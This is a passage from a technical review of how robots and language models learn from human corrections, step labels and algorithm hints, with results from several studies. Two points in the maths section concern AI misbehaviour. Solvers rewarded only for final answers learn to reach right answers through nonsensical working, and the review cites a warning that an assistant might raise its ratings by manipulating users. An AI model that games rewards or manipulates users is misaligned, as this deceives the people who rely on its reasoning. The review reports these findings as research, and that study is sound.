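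The comparison does not isolate the effect of the corrections' length, because Qiu and colleagues also gave the corrections extra weight in training. They expect that more corrections of rare delays would help further, but warn that too many could teach the robot to wait needlessly. They did not test this by varying the number of corrections. They sometimes limited a correction to part of an action. If the operator stopped the robot's wheels and left its arms alone, training could ignore the arm movements, so that correcting one part did not overwrite a skill in another.

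### Why the robot should not copy the failure

In a recording of a rescue, a robot might miss a towel and lift an empty gripper before a person brings the gripper back and grasps it. SFT on the whole recording makes both the miss and the rescue more likely. HG-DAgger avoids this by keeping only the person's actions.

Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the damage in *RePO-VLA*, using a real two-armed robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. After training on successful demonstrations alone, the robot folded a towel in 40% of attempts. Adding whole recordings of failures and recoveries reduced this to 0%. When they removed the part before each recovery, success returned to 40%, the same as with demonstrations alone. Each of these figures comes from ten attempts. The trimmed recordings did help on the study's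 three other tasks, and average success across all four rose from 25.0% to 42.5%.

Most of these recoveries were not strictly takeovers. For the real robot, operators deliberately created a bad situation, such as a partly slipped object, and then steered the robot out of it. The learner had not made the mistake, so the recordings were closer to demonstrations of recovery than to corrections.

The full method keeps the failed stretches but labels every moment of the training data with a number. Successful and corrective actions get a 1, the stretch that led to a recovery gets a 0, and attempts that never recovered get a score that shrinks towards the end. In use, the model always receives a 1, which prompts it to produce the kind of action that made progress. Liufu and colleagues then increased the recovery recordings from 50 to 100 and then 200 per task. With these three amounts, the robot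 folded the towel in 30%, 60% and 70% of attempts and poured water successfully in 50%, 80% and 90%.

The benefit of extra recovery data depended on labels that distinguished the corrections from the mistakes. Training on the same fourfold collection without those labels gave a 20% success rate on the towel, half that of demonstrations alone. At the original amount of recovery data, even the model trained with labels folded one fewer towel in ten than the model trained on demonstrations alone.

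RL can reward the mistake in a different way. Teegavarapu and colleagues gave the robot a bonus for every step that a person controlled, to encourage it to explore the places where corrections led. But RL normally passes credit back to the actions that came before a reward, which here include the mistakes that made the person take over. In a simple grid, the bonus spread to the squares the robot had visited before takeovers, and the robot got stuck without reaching the goal. They solved this by keeping a second estimate of future success that ignores the bonus, so that the bonus still rewards the person's action but not the mistakes before it.

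### The quality of human corrections

HG-DAgger treats the person's actions as correct. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked this assumption by using their reference policies to score the human's and the robot's actions in the same situation. The human action scored higher in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. If human and robot were equally good, the figure would be about 50%, so some participants' corrections were only slightly better overall than what the robot was about to do.

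By the end of 30.1% of takeovers, the robot was further from success than when the person took over, and 83.0% of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have. Takeover actions were also worse than the actions in ordinary human demonstrations. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many steps would remain after each human action and divided this by the number remaining after the best action. The ratio averaged 3.16 for takeovers and 1.91 for demonstrations.

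These scores may be too harsh. A person can usually undo one small movement in a few steps, so a threefold delay may partly reflect errors in the reference policy's estimates. The participants had all operated robots before, but here they used a hand controller that could not rotate the gripper, and watched through two camera views. Takeovers also tend to begin in awkward positions, where a good action is harder to find. A person may also have been trying a different solution, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp it from the right. Either grasp could work, but a policy that imitates both might attempt one in between.

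If corrections are this unreliable, a robot should do better by treating them as suggestions. Q-OIL imitates them only weakly and relies mainly on the bonus and on whether the task succeeds. With four people supervising two simulated tasks, it succeeded more often than HG-DAgger and the other methods tested. On a real robot that had to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack, it succeeded in 50% of 30 attempts. A version without the bonus succeeded in none, although the operator had taken over 36 times during its training and only 17 times during Q-OIL's. A robot that learns quickly needs less rescuing, so the amount of correction depends partly on how well training is going, and this comparison doesn't show that fewer corrections caused the better result.

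### New attempts and new situations

All of these results come from tasks on which the robots had received corrections. The table shows what changed between training and testing in the five studies that measured takeovers or recoveries in the most detail.

| Study | Test on the trained task | Test on new objects, layouts or tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | New random arrangements of stationary cars | None beyond these arrangements |
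| Tang and Zhi | 25 unassisted attempts per task | None for the trained policy; moving a box by 5 cm tested only the switching |
| Qiu and colleagues | Unassisted attempts with the same partner robot | None; pausing the partner tested a kind of delay that training had covered |
| Liufu and colleagues | Ten attempts per task and condition | None; pushes, slips and moved objects tested recovery within the trained tasks |
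| Teegavarapu and colleagues | Varied starting positions | None |

The disturbances in RePO-VLA come closest to a test of wider recovery. Once in each attempt, a person moved an object, interfered with an arm or forced a slip, and the robot trained on the fourfold data still folded the towel 70% of the time. But Liufu and colleagues limit their claim to the families of failure that the model saw in training. Tang and Zhi showed that AutoIntervene also improves policies that generate their movements in other ways, but they trained and tested each policy on the same task.

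A robot that has learned to regrasp a slipping towel may have learned how to handle slipping objects in general, or only how to handle that towel. Testing it on a different cloth, or on a task for which it had demonstrations but no corrections, would help show which it learned.

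## Marking every step of a maths solution

A robot can copy what a person does when they take over from it, but a person who marks a maths solution line by line usually gives only a verdict on each step. SFT cannot use these verdicts as targets, so researchers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. They use its predictions to choose among the solver's solutions or to train the solver. The solver's performance on new problems then depends on whether the reward model can recognise good steps that nobody has marked.

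### How step labels reach the solver

A reward model is usually a language model with a different job. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained one to read a solution and predict, at the end of each step, the label that a person would give it. A solution's score is the probability that all of its steps are right, which they calculated by multiplying the probabilities *p_i* for its *n* steps:

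$$\text{score} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Suppose the reward model gives the three lines of the faulty multiplication from earlier (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, total 398) probabilities of 0.98, 0.10 and 0.90. The solution's score is the product of these, 0.09. A correct solution whose lines get 0.98, 0.95 and 0.96 scores 0.89.

The simplest use of these scores is search, in which the solver writes, say, 100 solutions and the highest-scoring one becomes its answer. This leaves the solver's parameters unchanged, but the scores can also be used to train it. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had a solver write 96 candidates for its next step, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and continued from there until the solution was complete. They then fine-tuned the solver on the finished solutions. Because the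 solver had written every line itself, people's labels affected only which lines it imitated and could not supply a correct step if all 96 candidates were wrong.

A reward model can also learn from outcomes alone. Every step of a solution then gets the same label, which depends on whether the final answer was right.

### Right answers from wrong working

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, compared step-by-step supervision with final-answer supervision on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, using a solver with 70 billion parameters. Annotators read the problem, a reference solution and the solver's attempt, and marked the first major mistake. All steps before it counted as right and the rest as wrong. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. The reward model trained on final answers had far more data, because a program could check the answers to 96 attempts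 at each of about 7,100 problems.

The study measured two kinds of error on new GSM8K problems. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The reasoning error is the share of solutions that reach the right answer but contain at least one wrong step. Human raters judged the reasoning error on 200 solutions per method.

| How the solver learned | How it chose among 96 attempts | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
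|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT on human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| RL on final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| SFT on human-written solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| SFT on human-written solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| SFT, then RL with outcome-trained reward model | The same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
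| SFT, then RL with step-trained reward model | The same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, RL on final answers and SFT had nearly the same final-answer error, but RL had a much higher reasoning error. This form of RL fine-tuned the solver on its own attempts that reached the right answer, regardless of the reasoning. In one example, the solver wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still correctly concluded that a man who uses six masks a day uses 12 in two days. Nothing in its training discouraged such mistakes. SFT on people's solutions did discourage them, but it used demonstrations rather than corrections, so this comparison provides little evidence about the effect of correction.

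The human step labels made little difference. When the SFT solver chose solutions using the step-trained reward model instead of the outcome-trained one, its reasoning error fell from 4.4% to 3.5%, but the raters disagreed too often for this drop to mean much. The error fell from 0.6% to 0.5% when counting only errors that both raters saw, and from 8.3% to 6.5% when counting any error that either saw. The step-trained model had also learned from both kinds of label, because it started from the outcome-trained model's parameters.

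The outcome-trained reward model did well because it had learned to judge steps without step labels. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect recognising a wrong step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. They also warn that maths may be a special case, since a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. An assistant, by contrast, might get better ratings by manipulating its users.

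An out-of-distribution test used pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder collection of competition problems. All the solvers got 60% to 70% of the final answers wrong, with no noticeable trend by type of supervision.

### Eight hundred thousand labels

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected far more step labels and used a stronger model, GPT-4 before any instruction training. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. They knew the right answer but had no reference solution. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model scored highly but that reached a wrong final answer. The training set contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

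The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. It beat majority voting and an outcome-trained reward model, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. However, the outcome-trained model was trained on a different set of solutions, about ten times as large and chosen at random, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels.

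Lightman and colleagues considered a matched comparison with human labellers too expensive. They used the large step-trained reward model as the labeller instead, and trained much smaller reward models on its judgements. For each problem they sampled between 1 and 200 solutions, and they labelled the same solutions in three ways:

- The large model marked the steps up to the first mistake.
- The large model gave one verdict on the whole solution.
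- A program checked the final answer.

Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. A model imitating human markers did the correcting, so the experiment is more direct evidence for the value of knowing where a mistake is than for the value of human marking.

The second and third methods are both possible baselines for outcome supervision. A final-answer check accepts solutions that reach the right answer by luck. The large model often rejects them, and reward models trained on its whole-solution verdicts did noticeably better than those trained on the answer check. Step labels therefore have two advantages over the answer check, locating the mistake and rejecting lucky solutions. Only a comparison with the large model's verdicts isolates the first advantage, because step labels and those verdicts give the same information about a correct solution, and for a wrong one the step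 labels add only the position of the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues prefer the large model's verdicts as the baseline but leave the choice to the reader.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* attributes the difference between its result and DeepMind's earlier one to scale. On its curves, a little step supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which matches what Uesato and colleagues found at DeepMind with 1,560 marked solutions. In the paper's small-scale experiments, concentrating the marking on convincing wrong solutions made each marked solution about as useful as 2.6 chosen at random.

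Lightman and colleagues tested the large reward models on questions from outside their training set, taken from recent American school exams and maths competitions. The solver generated 100 solutions to each question.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome-trained reward model | Step-trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
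| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The chemistry and physics questions are the harder test of transfer, because the labelled solutions were all to maths problems. The step-trained model was ahead on both, while the outcome-trained model did worse than a simple majority vote. Over all the exams, the step-trained model led the outcome-trained one by about 21 questions. These were the large reward models, whose training data was not matched, so the choice of convincing failures may account for some of that lead. The reward model's ability to assess solutions carried over to new subjects, but the solver was the same throughout, and Lightman and colleagues did not test whether training it with the reward model would improve its own performance in those subjects.

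### Step labels without people

Marking steps by hand is slow, and researchers soon found ways to derive step labels from final answers. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) analyses a common approach, in which a program stops a solution after some step, has a model finish it many times, and records how often the final answer is right. Suppose 60% of attempts at 17 × 24 succeed from the start, 80% succeed after "17 × 20 = 340", and only 10% succeed after the incorrect next step, "17 × 4 = 58". The program can label each step with the success rate (80%, then 10%) or with the change in that rate (up 20 points, then down 70).

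Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the change in success rate at each step is sound, while rewarding the rate itself can favour the wrong solver. The changes along a solution add up to its final result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the success rate at the start. Since the starting rate is the same for every solution to a problem, a right solution always earns more than a wrong one. But when the reward is the rate itself, a wrong solution that looks promising until its last line can earn more (0.8 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.7) than a right one with a difficult middle (0.3 + 0.3 + 1 = 1.6).

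Automatic labels also mean something different from a person's labels. A correct but difficult step gets a poor label if the model rarely continues from it successfully, and a mistake lowers the label only slightly if the model usually repairs it.

Other developers have trained reasoning models largely on outcome rewards. Jia and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, as an example of learning directly from outcomes. The model's success weakens the case for step labels where a program can check the answer. Uesato and colleagues had recommended outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and step feedback for other tasks.

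### Agents that use tools

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) compared step and outcome labels for agents that search the web or run code, whose tasks are often harder to check than sums. An 8-billion-parameter language model attempted generated tasks, and GPT-4o marked each step and rewrote the wrong ones. Reward models trained on these labels then chose among 30 attempts at each of 485 new tasks with human-verified answers. When the attempts came from the original 8B model, the step-trained reward model picked a right answer 42.7% of the time and the outcome-trained one 23.9%. When they came from a fine-tuned version, the step-trained reward model reached 60.3%, about 11 points ahead of the outcome-trained one.

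Labelling each step's thought, choice of tool and tool input separately lowered the score from 60.3% to 49.5%, which removed nearly all of the lead over outcome labels. Nath and colleagues suggest that detailed labels are noisier and constrain what the reward model can learn. Leaving the tool's output out of the marked steps also lowered the score, from 60.3% to 55.4%.

Nath and colleagues' result depends heavily on how they combined the step scores. They ranked each attempt by its highest-scoring step. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, gave only 23.1%. An agent can recover from a failed search, so one bad step doesn't necessarily ruin the attempt. But the highest-scoring step tended to come late, when the agent may already have seen the answer, so this method may have worked partly by judging outcomes. Nath and colleagues also tried several ways of marking and combining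 steps on the same benchmark and reported the best, which favours the step-trained model.

*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a different form of process-level supervision. A language model read the student's attempts and wrote reflections on what was good or bad about the individual steps. The student learned by SFT to write these reflections when given the task, and this SFT alternated with RL. The student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on 300 tasks. Its new tests involved unfamiliar tools, which it had to call either in the format it knew or in a new one. The table gives average scores in per cent.

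| Training | New tasks of the same kind | New tools, familiar format | New tools, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| SFT alone | 16.75 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| SFT, then RL | 17.25 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| RL alternating with SFT on right answers to failed tasks | 20.0 | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| The same, with reflections added | 25.75 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

SFT alone tied the student so closely to the training format that it scored zero in the new one. (Its reported average of 16.75 is doubtful, because the four scores listed beside it have a mean of 8.) Alternating SFT with RL prevented this complete failure, and adding reflections recovered another three or four points on unfamiliar tools. The untrained model still scored higher on both tests than every model trained with SFT, so training with reflections also made the student less general, though by less than the other methods that included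 SFT. The benefit of reflections may not be robust, because on tasks of the same kind as those in training, they lowered the score of a second model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 23.25 to 19.5. Hao and colleagues report the tests with unfamiliar tools for the first model only.

### Whether step labels are statistically necessary

These experiments leave open whether step labels contain information that a learner couldn't get from enough outcomes. Jia and colleagues argue that under certain conditions they do not. They consider a fixed set of *N* recorded attempts, each with *H* steps and only a total reward at the end. The learner looks for a rule that assigns a reward to each step so that the rewards in every attempt add up to its recorded total. It can then train a solver as if somebody had labelled the steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in judging a solver π by these inferred rewards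 satisfies

$$\left|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here *J* is the solver's true expected reward, *Ĵ* is the estimate, and |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward rules, one of which must be the true rule. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

The coverage term *C* is the largest ratio of how often the solver takes an action in a given situation to how often that happens in the recorded attempts. If the solver makes a move in 20% of its games and the move appears in 5% of the recorded games, the ratio for that move is 4.

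Totals can reveal the value of single steps if many attempts reach the same situation by different routes and leave it in different ways. In one attempt, an error of +1 on an early step could cancel an error of −1 on a later one, but across many attempts the errors would have to cancel in every combination, which is possible only if they hardly vary. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step labels probably comes from shortcomings in the algorithms that learn from outcomes.

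The argument relies on different attempts passing through the same situations, as when several chess openings lead to one position. A language model's situation is all the text so far, so two solutions that begin differently can never reach the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that *C* then essentially becomes a ratio for whole attempts. If a solver is twice as likely to take each of 20 steps in some solution as the solver whose attempts were recorded, that ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million.

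The guarantee has other limits even with good coverage. The bound requires *N* to grow with the cube of *H*, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the data needed by eight if nothing else changes. The guarantee covers fixed records, not data that a solver collects while it learns. It also concerns only the total reward, so if that reward is a mark for the final answer, a solver could satisfy the guarantee with the kind of nonsensical working that Uesato and colleagues found.

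Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, analyses long chains of steps where coverage does fail, and asks how far apart the labels can be. The idea is that each later step blurs the effect of an earlier one. A solver may recover from a bad step or spoil a good one, so the final answer says less and less about steps further back. Let Δ² measure how distinguishable a good step and a bad one are immediately afterwards, and let η be the largest fraction of this difference that can survive each further step. To tell the two apart from a label *d* steps later, with error rates that add up to at most ε, a learner needs at least *n* attempts:

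$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{d}\,\Delta^2}$$

With outcome labels, *d* is the distance to the end of the solution. With a label every *k* steps, *d* is at most *k*. The table applies the bound to a 100-step solution with η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, and gives the minimum for the steps furthest from their next label.

| Steps between labels | Step labels per attempt | Attempts needed | Step labels in total |
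|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (outcome only) | 0 | about 305,000 | 0 |
| 50 | 1 | 1,572 | 1,572 |
| 25 | 3 | 113 | 339 |
| 10 | 9 | 24 | 216 |
| 5 | 19 | 14 | 266 |
| 1 | 99 | 9 | 891 |

A single label halfway through reduces the attempts needed by a factor of almost 200. Placing labels closer together saves fewer and fewer attempts and adds work to each one. In this example, labelling every tenth step requires the fewest step labels in total. Wider gaps are better if attempts cost little and markers are expensive, but the number of attempts grows exponentially with the gap. Emadi shows that even spacing is best when every step weakens the signal equally. Otherwise, the labels should be closer together where the signal weakens fastest.

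Each step's label must also cover the whole solution up to that point. If line ten follows correctly from a mistake in line three, checking line ten alone would not reveal the mistake.

The two theories are compatible, as Emadi notes, because they make different assumptions about coverage. How well they apply to a real reasoning model depends on η, which can vary greatly. The signal fades faster the more often a solver repairs a mistake or spoils a good start with a new one, and it would not fade if neither ever happened. Emadi's bound also applies to a learner that can judge a step only by the outcomes that follow it. A reward model built on a language model starts with some mathematical ability and can often detect a wrong line directly, which may explain why DeepMind's outcome-trained model agreed so well with people's step labels. The solutions that people marked there averaged only about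 six steps, so the final answer was usually close to the mistake.

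## Teaching an algorithm's intermediate steps

When a network learns a known algorithm, such as a procedure for sorting numbers, a program can easily list every intermediate state exactly. This avoids two problems with marking the steps of maths solutions: people disagree about which steps are wrong, and models that mark in their place make mistakes. Any benefit of step supervision for generalisation should therefore be easier to see with algorithms. Early experiments found that showing the steps often made no difference or did harm, but theorists have proved that it can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. These results are compatible, partly because the experiments test networks on much larger inputs than they trained on, a case that most of the theory does not cover.

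### The CLRS benchmark

Most of the experiments use CLRS, a benchmark of 30 textbook algorithms for tasks such as sorting, searching and finding shortest paths. It represents every input as a graph, a set of nodes with connections between them. In a sorting task, each number is a node. A small neural network stores information about each node and updates it in rounds, using the information stored for other nodes. One round usually corresponds to one step of the algorithm, and the network gives its answer after the last round. Networks typically train on inputs of up to 16 nodes and are tested on inputs of 64, so the test inputs are OOD in size.

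The developer can also train the network to predict the algorithm's intermediate states, called hints, after each round. Bubble sort, for example, repeatedly compares two neighbouring numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Its hints give the current order of the numbers and the positions of the two being compared. In the standard set-up, the network's predicted hints become part of its input for the next round, and it never receives the true hints during the test.

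Strictly speaking, hints are demonstrations, not corrections. The program runs the algorithm independently of the network's outputs, so if the network makes a mistake in round three, its target for round four is still the state the algorithm would have reached without the mistake. Hints therefore don't teach recovery the way DAgger's labels do. As in SFT, the networks learn by matching given targets, but this is not SFT because they start from random parameters.

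Even with a perfect record of the steps, the developer must choose what to show the network. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) notes that hints need enough information to guide the network but should avoid unnecessary complexity.

### Networks that did better without hints

In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022), Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues compared training with and without hints for three network designs. The table gives average out-of-distribution (OOD) scores over the 30 algorithms.

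| How nodes exchange information | With hints | Without hints | Algorithms with a higher score without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every node with every other | 51.0 | 60.0 | 22 of 30 |
| Along connections taken from the input and the hints | 52.3 | 57.0 | 20 of 30 |
| Along the same connections, weighted by attention | 44.7 | 49.5 | 16 of 30 |

Hints lowered the average for every design. But in the last two designs, removing the hints also changed which nodes could exchange information, so those comparisons don't isolate the effect of supervision.

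Some of the OOD failures had little to do with steps. In CLRS, each node carries its position as a number between 0 and 1. In a 16-node graph these numbers span the range, while the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph all have numbers below 0.25. Mahdavi and colleagues found that a network could run depth-first search perfectly on 16-node graphs but fail on a 16-node piece of a larger graph, where only the position numbers had changed. Depth-first search depends on the order of the nodes, and the network had learned to infer that order only from evenly spaced numbers.

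### Teaching the network what a step depends on

*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2023) argued that hints could help if developers used them differently. Its method, Hint-ReLIC, relies on the fact that a step usually depends on only a small part of the input. Bubble sort begins on the list [2, 1, 3] by comparing 2 with 1 and swapping them. It takes the same first step on [2, 1, 5, 3], because the extra 5 plays no part in that comparison. On [2, 5, 1, 3], the first step would be different, because bubble sort would compare 2 with 5.

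Hint-ReLIC takes a training input and a step of the algorithm, then builds a larger input on which the algorithm would take the same step. Training pushes the network to represent the step in the same way for both inputs. This replaces the usual training on predicting the next hint. The enlarged inputs had at most one node more than the largest training input, so the network was not trained on inputs near the test size.

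The largest improvement was on heapsort, another sorting algorithm, where the OOD score rose from 32.1% with ordinary hints to 95.2% with Hint-ReLIC. This is the paper's headline gain of roughly threefold. A network trained without hints scored 68.5%, so the gain over using no hints was much smaller. Hint-ReLIC did better than training without hints on 15 of the 17 algorithms tested.

Part of the improvement came from a simpler change. Many hints are pointers from one node to another, and Bevilacqua and colleagues added a second set that pointed in the opposite direction. With ordinary hint training, this addition alone raised heapsort to 49.1% and insertion sort from 75.3% to 87.2%. The full method reached 92.7% on insertion sort, so the reversed pointers could account for most of the gain there.

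### A sequence that a parallel learner need not follow

A few months later, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, argued that an algorithm's steps may be the wrong ones for a neural network. Insertion sort, for example, goes through a list from left to right and moves each number back to its place among the numbers already sorted. In CLRS, the answer to a sorting task is a set of pointers from each number to the one before it in sorted order, with the smallest number pointing to itself.

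Suppose the list is 5, 2, 4, 1. The table shows the order after each insertion and where each number's pointer would then lead.

| Stage | Order | 5 points to | 2 points to | 4 points to | 1 points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 2, 4, 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| After inserting 2 | 2, 5, 4, 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| After inserting 4 | 2, 4, 5, 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| After inserting 1 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

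A network in which every node receives information from every other node can set the pointers more quickly, by pointing each number to the largest number smaller than itself. All four pointers are then right after one round. But a network trained on the hints must reproduce the intermediate rows, and the hint loss would penalise it for finding the right answer in the first round. For example, the pointer from 4 is correct at the start, but the hints require the network to move it to 5 and then back again.

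Rodionov and Prokhorenkova looked for this difference in networks trained on insertion sort. They gave the networks lists of 64 numbers and recorded, after each round, how many pointers already matched the network's final answer. Without hints, almost all matched within the first few rounds. With hints, the pointers settled more gradually, in roughly the algorithm's order. The hint-trained network's predicted hints also did not lead reliably to its own final answer, so it may have learned the steps as a separate task. This evidence comes from one algorithm, and a network that works in parallel will not necessarily be more accurate.

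The same paper showed that earlier comparisons had been unfair to networks without hints. Predicting hints and receiving them back as input adds some computation to every round, and those comparisons had removed this computation along with the hints. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova restored the computation without supervising it, removed position numbers where the answer didn't depend on them, and set the number of rounds by the size of the input. For sorting tasks, they also added pairs of lists with different values in the same relative order, such as [3, 1, 2] and [9, 4, 6], and trained the network to represent both alike. Any algorithm that sorts by comparing numbers treats two such lists identically, so this training teaches the network something useful about sorting without prescribing any steps.

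| Task (64 nodes) | Ordinary hints | No hints | Hint-ReLIC | No hints, redesigned | Redesigned, with paired inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 32.1 | 68.5 | 95.2 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| Insertion sort | 75.3 | 77.3 | 92.7 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| Binary search | 74.6 | 93.2 | 89.7 | 85.3 | 87.1 |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5 | 57.6 | 76.8 | 66.4 | – |
| Shortest paths between all pairs | 46.5 | 40.8 | 72.2 | 42.2 | – |

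The redesigned network beat ordinary hint training on 14 of 18 tasks. That count slightly overstates its advantage, because a network without hints learns only one sorting task, and its single score counts four times, once against each of four sorting algorithms. Hint-ReLIC kept a clear lead on some of the harder graph problems, including 30 points on shortest paths between all pairs. The best methods for sorting and for these graph problems both teach the network which features of the input it can ignore. For larger inputs, this may be more useful than a record of the steps alone.

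### What later work found

Newer studies have not settled whether hints are worth using. *FloydNet* (2026) reports that hints improved performance on six CLRS tasks, including depth-first search and finding the longest sequence that two strings share, but not on most of the others. Predicting hints takes extra memory, so the networks trained with hints had only 8 layers, while those trained without them had 32 to 80. The paper therefore does not treat the result as evidence that hints are inherently worse.

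Other work has examined whether networks trained on hints follow the steps at all. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) uses the term "rush-to-output" for networks whose internal states support the final answer without faithfully following the algorithm. Networks that do match the hints can also fail. The network in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) matched every hint in training, but on graphs outside its training range it marked nodes as reached before the search had got to them. Its perfect record on small graphs therefore did not show that it had learned a rule that would match the algorithm on other graphs.

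Rodionov and Prokhorenkova returned to supervising steps in 2025. In their newer design, the network receives the true state at the start of each step during training, and states can take only a limited set of values.

### Learning from answers and learning from chains

Theorists ask a more limited question, which is how many examples a learner needs if somebody shows it the steps. Whereas the earlier results on step labels as rewards concern judging a solver's attempts, here the learner sees correct steps written out. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, study an unknown rule *f* that reads a string and produces the next token. Applying it *T* times to a prompt *x* gives a chain:

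$$z_1 = f(x),\quad z_2 = f(x z_1),\quad \ldots,\quad z_T = f(x z_1 \cdots z_{T-1})$$

The last token, *z_T*, is the answer. A learner trained on answers alone sees *x* and *z_T*, while one trained on full chains sees *x* and every token from *z*₁ to *z_T*. Both must then predict only the answer for new prompts from the same distribution. The sample complexity, *m*, is the smallest number of examples that guarantees an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

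With full chains, Hanneke and colleagues prove that

$$m_{CoT}(\varepsilon,\delta) \le \frac{c}{\varepsilon}\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where *c* depends on the set of rules that the learner considers possible. The length of the chain does not appear. This holds if the set has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label with yes and no in every possible combination. With answers alone, the number of examples may stay constant as chains get longer, grow in proportion to *T*, or grow at almost any rate in between. Going from 10 steps to 1,000 could thus require 100 times as many answers, or no more than before.

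The guarantee covers new examples of the same kind, with chains of the same length as in training. It does not cover a network trained to sort 16 numbers and then tested on 64, so the disappointing results with hints do not contradict it.

### How much a chain reveals

Some chains teach much more than others. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how well the steps expose a wrong rule. For each rule whose answers are wrong on more than a share ε of inputs, they take the probability that it nevertheless produces the same steps and the same answer as the true rule. The CoT information is the negative logarithm of this probability for the wrong rule that is hardest to detect:

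$$I(\varepsilon) = \min_{h\ \text{wrong on more than}\ \varepsilon}\ -\log \Pr_x\left[h \text{ and the true rule agree on steps and answer}\right]$$

If the learner is choosing among |𝓗| possible rules, the number of examples it needs is at most

$$m = \frac{\log|\mathcal{H}| + \log(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

Suppose a wrong rule gives the wrong answer on 1% of inputs but produces different intermediate steps on half of them. It would match *m* correct answers with probability 0.99^*m*, and *m* full chains with probability 0.5^*m*. To reduce the chance of a match below 1%, the learner needs 459 answers or 7 chains. If the steps were unrelated to the rule that produces the answer, they would not reduce the number of examples needed.

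Altabaa and colleagues tested the measure on simulated machines that read ten symbols, moved between a few internal states, and accepted or rejected the string. The chain listed the states each machine passed through. The measure predicted that learning a machine perfectly would take about 600 times fewer examples with chains, and the simulations showed reductions of between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. For a different class of rules, which computed each token from the previous eight, the reduction was only about fivefold. In both cases the learner, unlike a neural network, picked at random from all the rules that fitted its data.

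They also varied how much of the chain the learner saw. Revealing more states always increased the CoT information, but with diminishing returns, because the early states had already ruled out most of the wrong machines. Gokul and Meher (2026), in *ORION*, varied the share of supervised steps for a network that tracked a sheet of paper through a series of folds. On an OOD test, the network got 10.1% correct with one supervised step per training problem, 9.9% with all steps supervised, and 9.5% with none. This comparison was exploratory and used a single random seed.

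Showing the steps can never increase the number of examples a learner needs if one of its possible rules produces both the answers and the steps. Altabaa and colleagues point out that it can do harm otherwise. If a learner has a rule that gets every answer right, but none of its rules can reproduce the steps on any input, then requiring both the steps and the answer to match makes every rule fail on every example. The training data then give the learner no reason to prefer the rule with the right answers. A network that can sort in parallel but struggles to imitate insertion sort may have a milder version of this problem.

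### The largest possible saving

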